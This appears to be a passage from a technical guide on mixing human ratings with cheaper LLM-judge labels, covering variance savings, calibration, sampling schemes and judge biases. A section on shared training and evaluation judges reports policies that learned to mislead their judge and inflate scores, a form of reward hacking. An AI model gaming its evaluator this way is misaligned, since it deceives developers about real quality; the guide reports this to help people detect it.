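In this example, the win rate is 50%, human labels cost $1.30 each, AI labels cost $0.01 each, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time.

1. The variance of the human ratings is V = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The judge differs from the person on a fifth of responses, and each squared difference is 1, so M = 0.2 and V − M = 0.05.
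3. The two terms are 1.30 × 0.05 × p = 0.065p and 0.01 × 0.2 / p = 0.002/p. They are equal when p² = 0.002/0.065 = 0.0308, so p = 0.175, and people rate 17.5% of the responses.
4. The cost per response is 0.175 × $1.30 + $0.01 = $0.238.
5. The variance per response is 0.05 + 0.2/0.175 = 1.19.
6. Cost times variance is 0.238 × 1.19 = 0.283. With human ratings alone it is 1.30 × 0.25 = 0.325.

The variance is therefore 13% lower at equal cost. With $1,000, the developer gets AI ratings for about 4,200 responses and human ratings for 737 of them, and the standard error falls from 1.80 to 1.68 points.

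With 90% agreement, M is 0.1. People then rate about 7% of the responses, and the variance falls by 51%. If agreement is below about 75%, the AI judge's raw labels do not help. At exactly 75%, M equals V, so the judge's labels are no closer to people's ratings than a guess of 0.5 for every response.

Many judges are near this limit. Banerjee and colleagues compared their evaluation judge with two people. It agreed with them on 72% and 76% of helpfulness comparisons, and on 78% and 66% of summary comparisons. These figures come from only 50 comparisons per task.

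Cheaper AI labels would not help much either. Even free labels could reduce the variance by at most 1 − M/V, which is 20% at 80% agreement and 60% at 90%. AI labels at one cent are already nearly free, so a developer gains more from a better judge than from a cheaper one.

### Calibrating the judge

A raw verdict treats every win as certain. Calibration replaces it with the probability that a person would agree. If the 80% judge is equally reliable on wins and losses, its wins become 0.8 and its losses 0.2. The squared difference is then 0.2² = 0.04 when the judge is right and 0.8² = 0.64 when it is wrong, so

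M = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

The best share falls to √(0.0077 × 0.16/0.09), or 11.7%. The cost per response is $0.162 and the variance per response is 1.458, so their product is 0.236, which is 27% below the human-only figure. That saving is about twice the saving from the same judge's raw verdicts.

| Agreement with people | People rate (raw) | Variance falls by | People rate (calibrated) | Variance falls by |
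|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 20.1% | 9% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 15.2% | 17% |
| 80% | 17.5% | 13% | 11.7% | 27% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 51% | 6.6% | 55% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues used Platt scaling for judges that give a score instead of a verdict. This method fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the probability that a human would say "yes", using some labelled examples from either an earlier evaluation or the start of the current one.

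Misjudging the agreement rate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose a developer expects 90% agreement from a raw judge and has people rate 7% of the responses. The variance is 10% lower than with people alone if the true rate is 80%, but 31% higher if it is 70%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human ratings are needed to reach a target precision. A standard error of one point requires 2,500 ratings if only people rate, at a cost of $3,250. With the calibrated 80% judge, it requires about 1,700 human ratings and costs $2,360 in total. The paper warns against replacing people in areas such as safety and mental health, where expert ratings remain the standard.

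The assumed price of a human label may also be too low for careful evaluation. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators an average of $25 an hour to compare responses on five criteria, check facts and write down their reasons. Each comparison took 12 minutes and so cost $5. At that price, the best share for the raw 80% judge falls to 9%, and the saving rises only from 13% to 16%.

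### Sending harder items to people

If the judge is more reliable on some responses than on others, people should rate the doubtful ones more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of asking a person is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that kind of response, u:

p = √( (a/h) × u / (V − M) ), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the judge that is right 80% of the time overall is right on 95% of easy responses and 65% of hard ones, and half the responses are of each kind. With raw verdicts, u is 0.05 for easy responses and 0.35 for hard ones, so people should rate 8.8% of the easy responses and 23.2% of the hard ones. This reduces the variance by 27%, compared with 13% when both kinds are equally likely to be rated. If the developer also calibrates the judge separately for each kind, the reduction is 43%.

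The developer has to estimate u, usually from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives a win probability of g, the estimate is g × (1 − g), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. This is risky when the judge is overconfident, because a response it gets wrong may have only a small chance of a human check. If that chance is 5%, a check adds a correction 20 times the size of the mistake.

### Results on real data

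Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. To reach a typical error of five points, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. But the expensive rater was another AI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each pair. The cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's votes, which is probably easier than predicting people's.

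The gains were smaller with human labels. On a question-answering dataset, the method consistently beat human labels alone, but sending harder items to people was barely better than using a fixed share. On a summarisation dataset, the AI judge was weak and the gains were small. A version given the AI's actual errors often did much better, so better estimates of when a judge is wrong could still improve results a lot.

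In these human-label tests, people first rated 200 examples so that the researchers could set the shares and calibrate the judge. At $1.30 each, those ratings would cost $260. The method also assumes that the developer has many prompts. A developer with $1,000 but only 1,000 prompts would have people rate about 76% of the responses, and the raw 80% judge would then lower the variance by only 4%.

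Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sorted responses into ten bins by the AI judge's score, had people rate the same fraction of each bin, and weighted each bin's average human rating by the bin's size. Suppose the high-scoring bins hold 60% of the responses and the low-scoring bins hold the rest. If people prefer 80% of the responses in the high bins and 20% of those in the low bins, the estimate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. The averages use only human ratings, so the developer does not need to calibrate the AI judge.

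In eight tests on human preference data, with labels for a quarter of the responses, binning lowered the squared error by 7% to 38%. Also correcting the result with the AI's scores would have removed at most another 3.5%, because binning had already used most of the information in the scores.

Across 19 question-answering systems, giving more human labels to the bins where the AI seemed uncertain changed the squared error by anything from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the AI was almost certain about its top bin, so that bin received 5 labels instead of 25, even though people rejected 23% of the answers in it.

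A more precise score for each model does not guarantee a better choice between models. With 250 labels per system, uneven sampling lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for equal sampling. A developer choosing between plans should therefore start with equal sampling within bins. Uneven sampling is worth trying if old labels show that people's ratings vary more where the judge is unsure.

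*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when the results so far determine when to stop, as when a developer stops paying for ratings once one plan is clearly ahead. If two plans are equally good and the developer tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, the chance of wrongly finding one rises from 5% to about 14%. The developer should either fix the number of ratings in advance or use intervals designed for early stopping, such as those in the paper.

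### What LLM judges get wrong

The human corrections remove a judge's average bias, but a biased judge agrees with people less often and so saves less money. Mikhailov and colleagues measured three common faults by comparing 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages.

The first fault is position bias. When judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, they chose whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons on average, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Their verdicts stayed the same when the order changed only 65% of the time, ranging from 31% for a small Qwen model to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. This fault is the easiest to fix, because the developer can ask in both orders and average the answers, which doubles the price of an AI label.

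Length is harder to deal with because longer responses are sometimes better. People chose the longer response 60.2% of the time, and judges chose it 64.9% of the time. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response almost equally often when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

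Judges may also favour their own style. In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge preferred that model's responses by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did. The pattern was irregular. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses but not GPT-4's, and one Llama model was slightly biased against its own. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety.

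A judge could rank its own answers highly because they are good or because it is biased towards them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates these explanations by having several judges rank the same answer. If outside judges give an answer an average rank of 3 and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 3 − 1 = 2 places. This only works if the outside judges don't share the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even in judges that scored responses against detailed rubrics, and it was stronger when the judge recognised the response as its own.

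Adding more judges helps less than adding more people. When one of Mikhailov's five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, and a majority vote of the five was slightly worse than the best judge alone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. The standard formula is

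effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With an assumed correlation of 0.4 between their errors, 32 judges are worth about 2.4 independent ones.

Reading a judge's explanation is not a reliable way to check its verdict. When a verdict was wrong, the explanation usually supported it, and human readers could work out the verdict from the explanation 87% of the time. In Mikhailov's data, a verdict counts as wrong if it differs from one annotator's label, which a second person reviewed, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

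These faults matter most when they affect two plans differently. If plan B's model writes longer answers than plan A's, a judge that favours length will overrate B's answers more. A correction measured on A's answers would then be too small for B, so people need to rate a sample from each model.

### Using one judge for training and evaluation

Training makes the judge's mistakes more common because the policy learns to write responses that the judge overrates. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, it repeats those mistakes, and the inflated scores look like improvement. A judge that agreed with people on 80% of responses before training may agree on far fewer afterwards, and most of its errors may be scores that are too high.

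*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large open model as the "gold-standard" judge. The researchers used its labels to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges. When the smaller judge gave a score without reasoning first, its scores for the policy kept rising while the gold standard's began to fall. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and a developer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have missed it.

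When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies also scored very well against the gold standard. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering well. Their responses also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

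A separate judge for evaluation is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not replace human ratings. Even a small sample of human ratings would probably have exposed this failure. If an LLM judge reports a 90% win rate and the true rate among human raters is 50%, 100 human ratings, costing $130 in total, will show the gap clearly.

### Signs of a bad balance

Some problems show up during training, before the developer has paid for a full evaluation.

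| Sign | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores rise while human scores fall | the policy is exploiting the judge or reward model | go back to an earlier version and label new responses |
| Quality stays flat as data grows | the source has little left to teach, or there is still too little data | change the source, or test one much larger batch |
| Raters agree less often | unclear guidelines, poor training, or closer and harder pairs | have raters judge some old pairs again |
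| More responses stop mid-sentence | too much training on narrow data | run a full evaluation |

A developer can watch for the first sign by having people rate 500 of the responses the judge has already rated and subtracting the human win rate from the judge's. This costs $650 per version of the policy. If the judge is wrong about a fifth of the time, the gap has a standard error of about two points. A rise in the gap from 2 points to 10 would be visible, but a rise from 2 to 5 could be noise. If the gap remains after training on new labels, the labellers may share the judge's bias, and the developer should change the instructions or the labellers.

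Whether a curve rose before going flat helps explain why it is flat. In Banerjee's helpfulness experiments, the synthetic-data curve probably flattened because the source was exhausted, whereas the human-data curve was flat at first because $1,000 bought too few examples. Too few ratings in the evaluation can also hide a small improvement, and a model that already wins 95% of comparisons needs to be compared with a stronger reference.

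Riley and colleagues treat low agreement on individual items as a sign of excessive noise, and recommend clear guidelines and rater training to reduce it. They also warn that if rankings change when the evaluation is repeated, developers have no sound basis for improving or launching a model. But agreement also falls when the policy improves and its responses become closer in quality. To tell these causes apart, the developer can mix 500 pairs from the start of the project into the current work and have two raters judge each, at a cost of $1,300. If agreement on the old pairs has also fallen, the problem is probably the raters or their instructions. If it hasn't, the new pairs are harder, and a critic or expert raters may help more than retraining the current raters.

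As more synthetic data lowered Llama's win rate on summarisation, the share of its responses that stop mid-sentence, Banerjee's cheap warning sign, rose from 1.6% to 8.1%. Whenever a model's win rate changed by more than one point, this share moved in the opposite direction. The movement was sometimes very small, as on helpfulness, where Llama's share changed by only one point at the largest synthetic budget. The share also depends on the training data. Human-written summaries often leave out the final full stop, so models trained on them appear to stop early more often, but those responses are no more likely to lose. A sharp rise is a good reason to pay for a full evaluation, but a steady share does not show that further training is safe.
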